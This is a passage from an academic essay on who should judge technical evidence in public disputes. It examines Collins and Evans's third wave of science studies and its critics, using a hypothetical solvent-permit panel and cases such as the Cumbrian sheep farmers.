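Johansen and Upham's (2019) study of a Danish tender for a near-shore wind farm, *The post-normal politics and science of wind power planning*, supports the same conclusion. Members of the public objected, the environmental assessments were uncertain, and the coalition politics were unstable. Johansen and Upham propose that disputes over where to put energy projects produce several communities, which often organise themselves, rather than the single extended peer community that the theory suggests, in which everybody reviews the evidence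 together. Denmark's system for governing wind power is relatively transparent and inclusive, so exclusion by officials is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A rule for who may join can only be applied if someone controls admission. When people set up their own review groups, nobody can refuse them. Officials then have to choose which group's assessment to believe, and they still need a standard for that. If three groups read the same bird survey and reach three conclusions, knowing that all of them have a stake doesn't help officials choose.

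So Farrell's defence weakens the demand for an entry rule, but some criterion is still needed. She warns that people who promote participation without examining their own assumptions can misunderstand the situation, which can lead to extended peer review of poor quality. Her warning is a reason to want a criterion, since leaving out the people who know the answer is one obvious way to make a review poor.

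### Claims, norms, lots and judgement

Rip offered a stricter rule, under which participation "has to be earned on the basis of specific claims about the issues" and is not a citizen's right as such. His reason was practical: a debate needs some boundary if it is to settle, and a newcomer can upset the balance between the parties, so it makes sense to admit her only if she is likely to make the issues clearer. Under this rule, the resident who says that the consultant took his wind data from the wrong place has earned a hearing, while a neighbour who says only that she is worried has not.

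The great merit of this rule is that it doesn't depend on people's qualifications or where they live, but it favours those who are good at making claims. A company can keep paying consultants to produce specific claims. Someone whose knowledge is tacit may be unable to produce even one alone, although an interviewer might draw out several.

Another possibility is to admit people who commit to shared norms. Ravetz saw early on that something like this was needed. In an undated workshop note on the website of InSIS, a research institute at Oxford, he recalls that Krys Markowski, a student at Leeds, found a gap in his first book on the subject. Ravetz had relied on the idealism of an isolated academic community to maintain the quality of research. Markowski's work raised the question of what would maintain it among campaigners in the middle of a dispute. Perhaps the good ones would always fight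 fair, Ravetz writes, but "one would prefer not to base an entire philosophy on that assumption".

Kønig and colleagues collected 397 documents and drew from them a list of norms made up of five values, which they call TRUST: transparency, robustness, uncertainty management, sustainability and transdisciplinarity. They offer the list as a starting point for negotiation, and they treat norms as typical examples of good conduct rather than as a checklist of necessary and sufficient conditions. Using the list as a test of who may join would go beyond what they propose.

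It would also work badly. None of the five requires participants to be disinterested, which was one of the norms Robert Merton attributed to science. And a resident who cares more about the factory's jobs than its emissions could fairly complain that pledging support for "sustainability" would mean conceding the argument before it started.

People would also disagree about who had broken the norms. Ravetz mentions the PACE trial, which tested an activity-based treatment for chronic fatigue syndrome. Its promoters say that critics have harassed and even threatened them, and so have lost any claim to see the primary data. The critics include academics from the relevant disciplines and respected patients' groups. The promoters could accuse the critics of incivility and be accused in turn of a lack of transparency, so a panel that excluded everyone accused of breaking a norm would exclude both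 sides.

Random selection avoids these quarrels, and no interested party can exploit it by turning up in large numbers. The nearest case in Collins and Evans's appendix is a board of 12 residents selected by the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city asked the board whether local universities should be free to do research with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. Collins and Evans don't say that the city drew the names by lot. The board weighed evidence from supporters and opponents of the research and recommended allowing it, under conditions that broadly matched the national guidelines. Participants widely regarded the process as a success.

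The board's work suggests that ordinary citizens can hear technical testimony and reach a sensible conclusion. It is weaker evidence that they improved the assessment, since their conclusion was close to the existing national guidelines. Collins and Evans draw the modest lesson that non-scientists can lend credibility to a decision about science.

A lottery is also very unlikely to select people with rare knowledge. Suppose 40 of a town's 60,000 adults know how the factory's filters behave. A random panel of 12 has a chance of about 12 × 40/60,000, or less than 1 per cent, of including at least one of them.

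The remaining option is to judge case by case. Collins and Evans attribute this view to the sociologist Brian Wynne, who stresses that knowledge is local and offers no easy formula for identifying it. Under his approach, who is worth hearing depends on the situation. If officials plan to apply a finding on farms, they should ask people who work on them. When the public has to rely on what an institution says, people who have lived near it for years have some idea of how far to trust it.

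This is sensible, but it leaves the whole difficulty to whoever does the judging. American courts offer one way to handle that. In three rulings in the 1990s, the Supreme Court encouraged judges to screen expert testimony so that juries would hear only what was relevant and reliable. Everyone knows who made the decision, and the losing side can appeal. The chair of a residents' forum usually has neither the training for this nor anyone above her to correct a mistake.

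### Six people apply

The rules are easier to compare when applied to the same people. Suppose the town in the permit dispute has 60,000 adults. The regulator sets up a panel of 12 to judge the evidence on whether the solvent is harming anyone, and six people apply to join.

- The **company's toxicologist** lives in the town. He can cite tests in which rats suffered no nerve damage at high doses, but his employer will not release the raw data.
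- A **resident** of the street below the factory has kept a diary of the nights when the smell came indoors.
- A **fitter** serviced the filters twice a year for an outside contractor and has since moved away. She could tell from the sound of a fan whether a filter was working. When the regulator asks what she has to say, she answers that the filters "were never right".
- A **university toxicologist** from another city has studied how quickly children's bodies clear the solvent. She has no connection with the company.
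- A **campaigner** from a national pressure group has noticed that the company's health survey left out workers who had resigned through illness. He has also said in public that no study could persuade him that the solvent is safe.
- A **bus driver** from the far side of town is curious and fair-minded, and knows nothing about solvents.

In the table, case-by-case judgement means that a careful chair telephones each applicant and asks what they have seen or done. "Witness" means the chair would take the person's evidence but not offer them a seat.

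| Applicant | Has a stake | Makes a specific claim | Pledges shared norms | Lottery of residents | Careful chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company toxicologist | In | In | Out | 1 in 5,000 | Witness |
| Resident | In | In | In | 1 in 5,000 | In |
| Fitter | Out | Out | In | No chance | In |
| University toxicologist | In, as a scientist | In | In | No chance | In |
| Campaigner | In | In | In | No chance | Witness |
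| Bus driver | In | Out | In | 1 in 5,000 | Out |

The stake rule is easy to meet, since a bus driver qualifies just by breathing the town's air. A university toxicologist with no stake can join only because Funtowicz and Ravetz keep scientists as members anyway.

The pledge produces the oddest results, because a test of declared commitment is hardest on people who are candid about what they can't do. The company's toxicologist can't honestly promise transparency, so he stays out. The campaigner signs without hesitation, and nothing in the pledge obliges him to change his mind.

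Only the chair finds the fitter, who may know more than anyone else about what came out of the chimney. But the chair found her by making a phone call. Under the same rule, a busier chair might have seen only a vague complaint in the application and rejected it, and another might have given the company's toxicologist a seat because nobody knows the rat data better.

Some of the disagreement disappears if the panel separates giving evidence from judging it. The members can check the campaigner's point about the missing workers without giving him a vote, so there is little reason to restrict who may submit facts. Having a stake is a reasonable qualification for helping to choose the question, because that choice depends on what people care about. But neither open submission nor a stake helps the panel choose who should judge whether a measurement is good. The careful chair chose those people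 by asking what they had seen or done, which is close to the rule Collins and Evans proposed.

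## What boundary around expertise did the third wave of science studies propose?

The careful chair gave seats to people who had seen or done something relevant, regardless of their certificates. Collins and Evans wanted a general argument for choosing people this way. Since they didn't claim that scientists have special access to truth, they had to explain why scientists' advice should carry special weight. Their answer is that specialists have long experience of the matter that other people lack.

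This works only if expertise is real, meaning that whether a person has it doesn't depend on what her neighbours or a ministry think of her. The fitter, for example, was an expert on the factory's filters long before the regulator telephoned her.

### Three waves and two problems

Collins and Evans divide the history of science studies into three waves, and they apologise in advance for caricaturing almost everyone involved.

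During the first wave, in the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists mostly set out to explain and reinforce the success of science. People assumed that good scientific training entitled someone to speak with authority in her own field, and often in others. Technical decisions were made from the top down.

The second wave began in the early 1970s, after Kuhn's work. Its sociologists found that experiments and theories were not enough to end a scientific dispute, because scientists also had to decide whom to believe. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) lists some of the things gravitational-wave physicists consider when they judge a colleague's result, including the experimenter's personality and nationality, and the size and prestige of his university.

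Findings like these helped with what Collins and Evans call the Problem of Legitimacy, the public's refusal to accept technical decisions that certified experts make alone. If scientists rely partly on ordinary judgement, there is less reason to exclude everyone else. But second-wave sociologists tended to study "expert" as a label that people win or lose, which gave them no grounds for refusing it to anyone. This led to what Collins and Evans call the Problem of Extension, the need for a reason to limit participation once it reaches beyond certified experts.

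One of the paper's referees objected to this account of the second wave. According to the referee, sociologists had discovered that people negotiate the boundaries of expertise, but this had no connection with the idea that anyone should have a say in expert decisions. Collins and Evans replied that without a criterion for who is an expert, nobody can be ruled out. The referee had a point, since people can argue about where a boundary lies without doubting that there is one, and Collins and Evans say much the same elsewhere in the paper. But they also say that many readers took the second wave to imply unlimited extension, which can be true even if the second wave doesn't imply it.

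A more serious objection came from commentators who said that nobody can identify the real experts in a dispute until everyone knows whose claims won. Collins and Evans accept that historians may have to wait, but argue that politicians can't, because political decisions come faster than scientific agreement. A minister who has to act this year will choose some advisers over others, with or without a theory of expertise. In a 2019 chapter on the same programme, they distinguish the "right" decision from the "best" one. It may take half a century to learn which decision was right, but a government can make the best decision now by asking the best experts.

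Collins and Evans call work on the problem of extension the third wave. The second wave discredited the first, but the third does not discredit the second, and Collins and Evans continued to do second-wave studies themselves. They also admitted that extension was not the most pressing problem in 2002, because in most real disputes the problem was still that officials and credentialled experts made pronouncements in secret and shut other people out.

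### Where the line runs

In the first wave, the line between people who could judge technical questions and people who couldn't separated certified scientists from the rest of the public. Collins and Evans draw it between specialists, with or without certificates, and everybody else, including certified scientists who don't specialise in the question.

They reach this position by asking what distinguishes the *core-set*, the small group, perhaps only a dozen people, whose own experiments or theories bear directly on a scientific dispute. Its members belong because they have done the relevant work and spent years among others who do it. They have the same degrees as thousands of other scientists and sat no extra examination to join. Collins and Evans argue that if experience qualifies a physicist to judge a dispute about gravitational waves, it can also qualify someone who never took a degree.

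Everyone in the core-set of a physics dispute has both experience and scientific training, so the comparison shows that training is not sufficient, but not that it is unnecessary. Showing that would require cases in which people without any training knew things that the scientists needed. The paper's main example is the Cumbrian sheep farmers.

The new boundary also treats scientists as ordinary citizens on any question outside their specialism. The university toxicologist who applied to join the regulator's panel would have expert standing on how children's bodies clear solvent, but no more standing than the bus driver on the wind model.

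Collins and Evans are this strict because scientists outside the core-set learn about a dispute from journals, colleagues and the media, all of which simplify it. As a result, these scientists are often more certain of the outcome than the people doing the experiments, who hear every counter-argument. When two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at low temperatures, "suddenly there were experts everywhere", as scientists who had never worked on the subject rushed to reject the claim.

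Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" because a layman is by definition not an expert. They call people like the fitter *experience-based experts* and stress that these experts form small specialist groups. Skills that nearly everyone has, such as speaking a language, don't count.

Experience alone doesn't make someone an expert. A person who has spent thousands of mornings lying in bed isn't an expert at it, because anybody could do it as well on the first attempt. Astrologers are a harder case because drawing up a chart does take skill. Collins and Evans say that people must decide which fields are relevant before deciding who is good at them, and that a relevant field is continuous with the work of the core-set. The sheep farmers' knowledge of sheep connects with what radiation ecologists study, but astrology doesn't. Collins and Evans describe these remarks as "groping"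 and leave the problem unresolved.

### What an expert can do

The third wave's proponents based their categories of expertise on their own experience as sociologists studying science. A sociologist who wants to study a laboratory arrives with *no expertise*, meaning she can't follow the science well enough to analyse what the scientists are doing. After long contact, she may acquire *interactional expertise*, enough command of the field's language to hold an interesting conversation with its practitioners. Very occasionally, she reaches *contributory expertise* and can add to the science.

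A person can try to acquire interactional expertise and fail, as Collins did in the physics of amorphous semiconductors. If expertise were only a matter of being called an expert, he would have had less need to struggle with the physics.

*Referred expertise* is experience of contributing to one field, applied to another. Collins saw it in the managers of a large gravitational-wave project, who had come from high-energy physics. One scientist complained that after two years the project manager still didn't understand what detecting the waves involved. A manager answered that the technical side of running a big project was, if anything, more sophisticated than laboratory work. Collins and Evans mostly side with the manager, arguing that someone who has contributed to one science knows what contributing is like and can lead specialists in a related science better than a visiting sociologist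 could. They concede that General Groves, who managed the Manhattan Project, seems to be a counterexample.

Collins and Evans add two abilities that help people use expertise they don't have. *Translation* means conveying what one group knows to another. A translator needs interactional expertise in both fields and some of the skill of a journalist or novelist, which Collins and Evans can't define further.

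*Discrimination* means judging a claim by judging the people who make it. This includes considering whether they belong to the right scientific networks, whether they have been unreliable before, and whether their conclusion suits them suspiciously well. Most people can do this to some degree. Newspaper readers know that cold fusion failed, although Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field and went on believing in it, understood the science far better than they do. They learned from the media that mainstream scientists had agreed that he was wrong.

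People who live near an institution may be better than others at judging whether to trust what it tells them. Cumbrian farmers had dealt with the operators of the Sellafield nuclear plant for years, so they doubted the operators' statements more than a stranger would have. In the permit dispute, the residents' memory of the coating company's earlier promises would be useful in the same way, even if none of them could read a dispersion model.

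These categories improve on the vague equality of an extended peer community, but they don't establish how much weight the chairwoman should have given a smell diary relative to a dispersion model. Collins and Evans say that the right balance of contributory, interactional and referred expertise "has still to be worked out".

### The sheep farmers and the financiers

In 1986 rain carried radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster onto the Cumbrian fells, the high grazing land of north-west England. Government scientists had to advise on how to manage the contaminated sheep. Brian Wynne, who studied the episode, found that the farmers had a lot of relevant knowledge, such as how sheep behave on the fells and where rainwater goes. They also had long experience of sheep exposed to radioactive waste, because a nuclear plant had operated nearby since soon after the Second World War. The scientists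 were reluctant to take the farmers' advice.

Collins and Evans argue that Wynne's study shows two groups of specialists, the scientists and the farmers, of whom only the scientists had certificates. Many readers took the study as proof that the public has scientific expertise, but a hairdresser in the nearest town was also a member of the public and would have known nothing useful about hill sheep.

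But the farmers also owned the sheep. To separate ownership from knowledge, Collins and Evans imagine that just before the explosion some London financiers bought the farms as a weekend resort and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then hold much of the stake, but the farmers would still have all of the knowledge. Any sensible scientist would still ask the farmers about sheep, though the financiers would have a strong claim to be heard about compensation.

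The thought experiment is a direct objection to Funtowicz and Ravetz, whose stake rule would give the financiers a place in reviewing the evidence. It doesn't show that stake and knowledge often belong to different people in practice. In the real case the same people had both, which is partly why the study was so easy to read in two ways.

Collins and Evans also used the case to work out how two groups of experts can combine what they know. They offer these theses:

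1. Only one of the groups needs interactional expertise in the other's field.
2. The group that has it is the only one that can take responsibility for combining the knowledge.
3. The other group should have a representative with enough interactional expertise to make sure that the combination is honest.
4. Anyone who translates between two fields needs interactional expertise in both, though that may not be enough.

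So the scientists had to learn enough about hill farming to understand what the farmers were telling them, but the farmers didn't have to learn radiochemistry. Because the scientists were unwilling, the farmers needed someone to speak for them, and Collins and Evans suggest a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself. On the regulator's panel, the fitter who said that the filters "were never right" would need similar help, perhaps from an engineer who could find out what she meant and restate it as a claim about airflow.

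The weakness of the theses is that they give most of the responsibility to the group with the power to ignore the other. Collins and Evans say they leave power and vested interests out of the discussion, and hope good arguments will make it harder for officials to justify ignoring people like the farmers.

Collins and colleagues later explained more precisely what had gone wrong. The scientists had treated the problem as one of how long radioactive isotopes last and how they interact with soil and vegetation, which gave no reason to consult farmers. If they had described it as the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures, the farmers' knowledge would have been relevant from the start.

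### The activists who learned the science

AIDS treatment activists in San Francisco did better than the farmers. Collins and Evans think this was because the activists learned the language of the relevant science, as the sociologist Steven Epstein has documented. Once they could discuss clinical trials with researchers in the researchers' own terms, they gained entry to the core discussions.

Collins and Evans conclude that the activists should have been involved in the research sooner, not that outsiders should study harder. The activists had relevant experience before they learned the vocabulary, and the delay kept that experience out of the research. To shorten such delays, Collins and Evans recommend groups of intermediaries who would speak for uncertified experts as translators rather than campaigners. They admit that this suggestion is naive.

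Collins and Evans also mention the possibility that scientists listened to the activists only after the activists had begun to behave, and perhaps think, like scientists. If so, some of what the activists could have contributed may have been lost in the process. A translator would reduce that risk, because the people with the experience could keep their own way of talking about it.

In an endnote, Collins and Evans ask how far the activists represented all gay men in San Francisco, or everyone with AIDS. By their own principles, this matters less than it seems to, because an activist could be right about a flaw in a trial without representing anybody. He would, however, need a mandate to say which risks patients in general were willing to take.

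Scientists can be much more welcoming to uncertified experts who are useful to them. After Jacques Benveniste claimed that water could keep the biological effect of a substance diluted out of it, stage magicians, who know how people cheat, helped to investigate. Collins and Evans find this reasonable if the scientists wanted expertise about fraud, but suspect that the scientists often wanted a quick public rejection without the slow work of showing that there was no effect.

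### Two crashes in front of an audience

The cases so far all favour letting more people in. Collins and Evans say they would distrust a theory that always gave the same political advice, and they offer two cases in which the public should have done less of the judging.

On 17 July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a high-speed train into a flask of the kind that carried spent nuclear fuel by rail. The flask survived. Sir Walter Marshall, the board's chairman, said of the television audience, "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything."

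On 1 December that year, NASA and the US aviation authority deliberately crashed a remote-controlled Boeing 720 in California, with 75 dummies on board, to test a jet fuel designed to make fires less likely after a crash. Viewers saw the aircraft burn, and newspapers reported that the fuel had failed.

According to specialists, neither test showed what it appeared to show. The organisers of the train crash had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon, and wheels could have dug into the ground and worsened the impact. There were also no rails beyond the point of impact that might have pierced the flask. The California crash was more violent than planned because a steel pylon went into one of the engines. The fire was less severe than it looked, unburned fuel had helped to cool the flames, and some passengers could have escaped.

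Collins later showed the train film to university audiences and asked them to criticise the test. They always missed the features the specialists had pointed out, so general education evidently did not help.

Collins and Evans don't propose leaving such tests to official experts. Greenpeace's specialists had found the faults in the train crash, and specialists from ICI, which made the aviation fuel, had defended the fuel. Both organisations had an interest in the result, and both belonged in the discussion because their specialists could interpret a crash.

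The cases are weaker evidence against an extended peer community. The viewers watched a spectacle, heard the organisers' interpretation and had no chance to question anyone. A panel of residents who had listened to Greenpeace's engineers for an afternoon might easily have understood the point about the wheels. The crashes do show that people can see a test without being able to judge it, and that an organisation can flatter the public by asking it to judge, in order to get the verdict it wants.

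### Two phases of one decision

Citizens still have a large role in Collins and Evans's scheme, but they exercise most of it separately from the assessment of evidence. Every technical decision in public life has a *technical phase*, which settles what the world is like, and a *political phase*, which settles what people want. The word "phase" comes from materials science, where it doesn't mean a step in a sequence. Both phases can go on at once. Collins and Evans contrast them in four ways:

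| | Political phase | Technical phase |
|---|---|---|
| How politics enters | Openly, as a legitimate influence | Only as a hidden influence, which scientists try to reduce |
| What entitles someone to take part | A stake | Merit |
| How people are represented | By survey or vote | By their own actions |
| Whether someone can send a proxy | Yes | No |

The first contrast restates their argument about phrenology, and the financiers illustrate the second. The others follow from what experts do. A survey can record how many residents want the factory to close, and a solicitor can speak for a landowner who is abroad. But an expert has to respond to unexpected results as they arrive, so she can't write down her contribution beforehand and hand it to somebody else.

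The table's ban on proxies is hard to reconcile with the advice that the sheep farmers should have had a representative. They are consistent if the representative only passes on what the farmers know and goes back to them when something new comes up. The farmers are then still exercising their own skill, but the ban is looser than it appears in the table.

The phases are hardest to separate in local planning. People who live beside the site of a proposed quarry know how it would damage the area. They may know little about how it would benefit the region, which planning specialists understand better. Interests also differ, since a quarry lowers house prices but brings jobs and trade. A labourer could therefore accept the homeowners' evidence about dust and still want the quarry. Collins and Evans concede that the phases may be impossible to separate at an actual meeting, though an analyst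 can still tell them apart.

In 2016 Collins and colleagues described in more detail how decisions pass between the phases. Citizens and politicians frame the problem, experts decide which kinds of knowledge it needs, and politicians then choose what to do with the answer. In the permit dispute, residents would help decide whether the regulator should worry about the yearly average or the worst nights. Experts would decide that studying the worst nights requires a meteorologist and someone who knows the filters. An elected council could then accept their finding and still grant the permit.

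The political phase always has priority, because Collins and colleagues don't want experts to govern. A government may reject the experts' advice, but it may not misrepresent how far the experts agree. Collins and colleagues accuse Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's president, of hiding behind a supposed scientific dispute over HIV drugs when researchers had reached a strong consensus. They say Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan did the reverse by acting as though economists agreed on policies that actually divided them.

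### How settled is the science?

How much room there is for citizens also depends on the kind of science. People who use cars and home computers help to determine what counts as a good design, so a large part of the public belongs in the technical phase. Collins and Evans distinguish four types of science that ordinary people don't take part in.

In *normal science* there is no serious dispute. Scientists can act as consultants, unless a court case or a larger controversy reopens the question.

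*Golem science* is unsettled for now, but specialists can expect to settle it eventually. Two of the examples from 2002 are whether certain genetically modified potatoes damaged rats' stomachs and how strongly "mad cow" disease was linked to Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in people. Outsiders without relevant experience should have no say in answering such questions, but they should have a large say in what to do in the meantime, because the specialists don't yet know the answers and may not be asking the questions that worry the public. As the specialists come to agree, which may take decades, they regain influence over what to do.

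*Historical science* deals with unique long-term changes in systems too complicated to model accurately, such as long-range weather forecasting and the effects of genetically modified crops on whole ecosystems. Since nobody can expect agreement in the foreseeable future, governments need more permanent institutions for bringing specialists and citizens together.

In *reflexive historical science*, the outcome also depends on what people decide to do. Collins and Evans put global warming in this category because future temperatures depend partly on future policy. Experts on politics and regulation therefore have a place in the technical phase. Citizens also matter because many policies fail without their cooperation.

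Collins and Evans say that post-normal science mixed up the last three types. The distinction between Golem science and historical science is an improvement because it helps a government judge whether waiting for agreement is likely to help. However, it works better for single questions than for whole subjects. Collins and Evans separate the questions about genetically modified organisms, putting those about rats in one category and those about ecosystems in another, but they place all of global warming in the least settled category. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and no future policy will change the result. Someone who applied the label to the whole subject could mistake a settled finding for an open question.

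### From a table of expertises to the Owls

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans arranged their categories into a "Periodic Table of Expertises". Much of the table concerns *meta-expertise*, or expertise about other people's expertise. Besides discrimination, meta-expertise includes *technical connoisseurship*, such as a householder's ability to tell whether someone has tiled a kitchen well, and *downward discrimination*, in which someone who knows a little recognises someone who knows less. Collins and colleagues give the example of a protester who made a mistake that takes very little science to see, arguing that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them.

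The 2016 paper revised the table and tried to list every way anyone can contribute to a technical decision. Its most useful addition is the whistle-blower. A clerk who finds that a laboratory has been inventing its readings can recognise and report the dishonesty without understanding the science, and the specialists can then throw the data out. This is an important exception, because Collins and colleagues rate most everyday judgements about experts' trustworthiness as too unreliable to count in the technical phase.

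Collins and Evans also had to say who would choose the experts. Politicians and the public had been wrong about the battery additive AD-X2 and the MMR vaccine, while scientists had been wrong about the sheep farmers. In *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017), they propose a new body called the Owls. The name develops a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman, that scientists need philosophers about as much as birds need ornithologists. Owls can turn their heads to look in opposite directions, and the members would look at both the technical and the social side of a dispute. According to *Do democracies need knOWLedge?* (2020), a review of the book, the classification also includes eagles (scientists) and hawks (scientific fundamentalists).

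The Owls would report what the relevant experts agree on and how strongly. They wouldn't say what the government should do. A minister could still refuse to fund a drug, but she would find it harder to claim that doctors were divided about whether it worked.

Descriptions of the membership differ. The 2016 paper has specialists in the disputed field working with social scientists who understand expertise. In *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*, his review of the book, Shalizi describes a "College of Owls" staffed by sociologists of science, with a few sociologically minded scientists. The difference matters because the sociologists would have interactional expertise at best. They might be able to find out who agrees with whom but struggle to tell whether a dissenter had found a real flaw. Counting citations wouldn't solve this problem because, as Collins and colleagues point out, new work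 has few citations and sheep farmers have none.

### Choosing science for its values

*Populism and Science* (Collins and Evans, 2019) defines an expert as someone whom a community of practitioners has trained and recognised. This usefully separates being an expert from being right, since experts often disagree and some must be wrong. But astrologers remain a problem for this definition, because they also train and recognise one another, and some have spent decades on questions that a government might want answered.

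Collins and Evans respond by giving more weight to experience gained while following scientific values. These values include trying to disprove one's own claims, setting aside self-interest and judging claims regardless of who makes them. They call the position *elective modernism* because it rests on a choice to value science. They defend the values by saying that it is "simply better" to act in this way, rather than by pointing to the success of science, and invite doubters to imagine a society that valued the opposite.

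The test has an advantage over a pledge of good conduct because it is based on how someone gained her knowledge instead of what she promises. It isn't limited to professional scientists, so a farmer who checks his hunches against his flock could pass it. But Collins and Evans offer no further argument to someone who sincerely doesn't share the values. They accept this, just as they accepted in 2002 that their case depended on a preference for a certain kind of society.

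Since then they have written less about how far participation should reach and more about governments that ignore experts altogether. The 2019 paper treats science as one of the checks and balances on a populist government, alongside the courts and a free press, and *The Third Wave and populism* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2023) develops that idea. In *Synthese*, Collins (2023) warned that democracies could slide into populism and then fascism. Collins and colleagues (2024) called the institution of science "a vital foundation of truth in democracy", a stronger claim than any Collins and Evans made about truth in 2002.

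In a reply to critics, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) say that both sides want to protect expertise from the new US government and to make the scientific profession more diverse. Collins and his co-authors want that diversity as a matter of social justice, which they say applies equally to any profession. Collins and Evans had argued in 2002 that women and members of ethnic groups have something special to contribute wherever their experience bears on the question, but that there could be no such thing as female physics.

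## Does the third-wave boundary hold?

Collins and Evans thought they had written a modest paper that colleagues would find interesting and then forget. In his foreword to Caudill, Conley and colleagues' (2019) *The Third Wave in Science and Technology Studies*, Collins recalls that critics instead accused them of bringing back technocracy and the social science of the 1950s. He also mentions rejected papers and grant applications, and exclusion from conferences.

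In 2003 *Social Studies of Science* printed comments by Sheila Jasanoff, Brian Wynne and Arie Rip, with a reply from Collins and Evans called *King Canute Meets the Beach Boys*. The charge of technocracy is fairly easy to answer, because Collins and Evans let a government ignore its experts as long as it is honest about what they advised. The objections about who defines a problem and who counts as an expert on it are harder to answer.

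### Power and recognition

Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, argued that Collins and Evans saw public participation too narrowly, mainly as a way to collect knowledge that scientists lack. But experts also exercise power on other people's behalf, and people need chances to challenge them, including over how they have defined the problem. Otherwise experts may give sound answers to the wrong question. A resident who knows nothing about solvents can still ask why the regulator relied on a consultant the company had paid.

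Collins and Evans can accept all of this and assign it to the political phase. Their scheme lets the resident demand a different consultant or vote out the council, but it gives her no say in what the solvent concentration is. That answers the complaint that they leave citizens out, but it doesn't fully answer Jasanoff's other point, that what a society accepts as expertise depends on its institutions and political culture. For example, an American court might admit a witness whom a British ministry wouldn't think of consulting.

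Rip's comment, *Constructing Expertise*, dealt with how people come to be accepted as experts. On this view, people and institutions build expert standing, and skill alone doesn't confer it. Collins and Evans reply that having a skill is different from getting credit for it. This seems right, because if recognition made someone an expert, nobody could say that the government's scientists were wrong to ignore the Cumbrian farmers, whom they did not recognise as experts. Recognition still matters in practice, though, because a regulator can consult only the experts she has noticed.

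### Who chooses the question?

Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, made the most damaging objection. He criticised "propositionalism", his term for treating a public dispute as though it were only about whether some statement is true, such as "this herbicide is safe". The people involved may disagree about what the issue is. Officials who ask only for evidence on safety have already decided that it is safety, although others may care more about whether anyone needs the product, or who will be responsible if the experts are wrong.

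As an argument against the third-wave boundary, the objection goes like this:

1. Nobody can say who is an expert on a question until somebody has decided what the question is.
2. Deciding what the question is means choosing which outcomes matter, and that depends on values.
3. Scientists have no more authority over values than other citizens do.

Citizens are entitled to a say in who counts as an expert, so the technical phase has no boundary independent of politics.

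In the permit dispute, who counts as an expert depends on what the regulator asks. If she asks whether the yearly average will stay under the cap, the dispersion modeller is an expert and the fitter is irrelevant. The reverse is true if she asks whether the company can be trusted to keep its filters running.

In 2003 Collins and Evans replied, in essence, that they were concerned with a later stage. However broadly people define a dispute, it will still contain questions of fact, and not everyone is equally able to answer them. Collins and colleagues later conceded more, applying Wynne's statement that "the proper participants are in principle every democratic citizen" to what they call *political framing*, the choice of which questions to ask. They also accept that treating an issue as a public health problem rather than an economic one changes which experts are relevant and what standards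 they should meet.

But they reserve for experts the next step, *technical formulation*, which is working out which fields bear on the question, so part of the conclusion doesn't follow. A patient who complains of chest pain will probably see a different specialist from one who complains of a rash, but her complaint doesn't give her a say in who is good at cardiology.

It is hard to decide who should do the formulating. Collins and colleagues give the job to the Owls, who are supposed to find out which fields are relevant. But the Owls include specialists from those fields, so choosing them requires already knowing the answer. In Cumbria, the radiation scientists would have been the obvious experts to appoint, and they had seen no reason to ask a farmer. A sociologist on the panel might have noticed the omission, but Wynne described it only after it had caused trouble.

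Collins and colleagues admit that scientists sometimes reconsider which knowledge is relevant only after determined political action. Steven Epstein, whose study of the AIDS activists they had used, pointed out that the activists would not have influenced drug trials without their political campaign. Collins and colleagues agree, but say that the campaign achieved a better technical formulation. Both descriptions can be true, but officials who left formulation to the experts would have had no reason to hear the activists until the activists had campaigned loudly.

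Someone may also gain from a bad formulation. Collins and colleagues call the exclusion of the farmers a technical mistake because they assume nobody wanted the sheep to stay radioactive for political reasons. That assumption would be unsafe in the permit dispute, because the company benefits if nobody thinks to ask about the filters.

Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) give a more practical reply in *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*. They recommend asking and answering as many technical questions as is reasonable, and publicising both questions and answers as widely as possible before anyone makes the political decision. The regulator could then have the consultant model both the yearly average and the worst hours, which might take him an extra afternoon. This is good advice when questions take little time or money to answer. But if a question needs a ten-year health study, somebody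 has to decide whether the study is worth the money, which reopens the argument over framing.

### Gravitational waves and power lines

Values can also affect the technical phase after everyone has agreed on the question, because scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. Collins invented a case to test this, based on the physicist Joseph Weber's claim around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves. Other physicists came to reject the claim because the waves would have had to be implausibly strong. Collins asked whether physicists should take claims to have detected such strong waves more seriously if the waves, combined with living near an overhead power line, caused cancer.

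Collins and Evans (2015) answer in *Expertise Revisited I* that the physicists should not change their minds about the waves, because the danger of cancer is no evidence that the waves exist. But the physicists should change how they present their doubts to the government. If they thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the waves were real, that chance could be too low to justify another detector but high enough to justify stopping a council from building houses under the cables.

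This is a good answer, and it shows how the same finding can serve both phases without politics altering it. But it relies on scientists being able to say how uncertain they are. Collins wrote that the physicists he studied had "already discounted their uncertainties even though they may not have articulated them". A scientist who decides that a doubt is too small to mention has made a judgement about what matters, and a minister who never hears of the doubt can't correct that judgement. Collins suggested that outsiders who understood the field might help bring such doubts back into view.

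Collins and colleagues also agree with the philosopher Heather Douglas that science can't be entirely free of values, but they worry about treating this as a reason to give citizens the right to judge technical matters.

The distinction between the two phases therefore holds as a rule about what counts as a reason. A stake in the outcome can be a reason to ask a question, pay for a study or act cautiously, but never a reason to believe a measurement. The distinction is much less useful for deciding who should take part, because someone must first decide which fields are relevant, and that person may be mistaken or have an interest in the answer.

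### Astronomy and astrology

Even when a question is clearly framed, it may not be clear which fields can help answer it. In 2002 Collins and Evans admitted they had almost nothing to say about why astronomy counts as a relevant field and astrology does not. If a minister asks whether next year's harvest will fail, both an agronomist and an astrologer with thirty years' practice will offer an answer.

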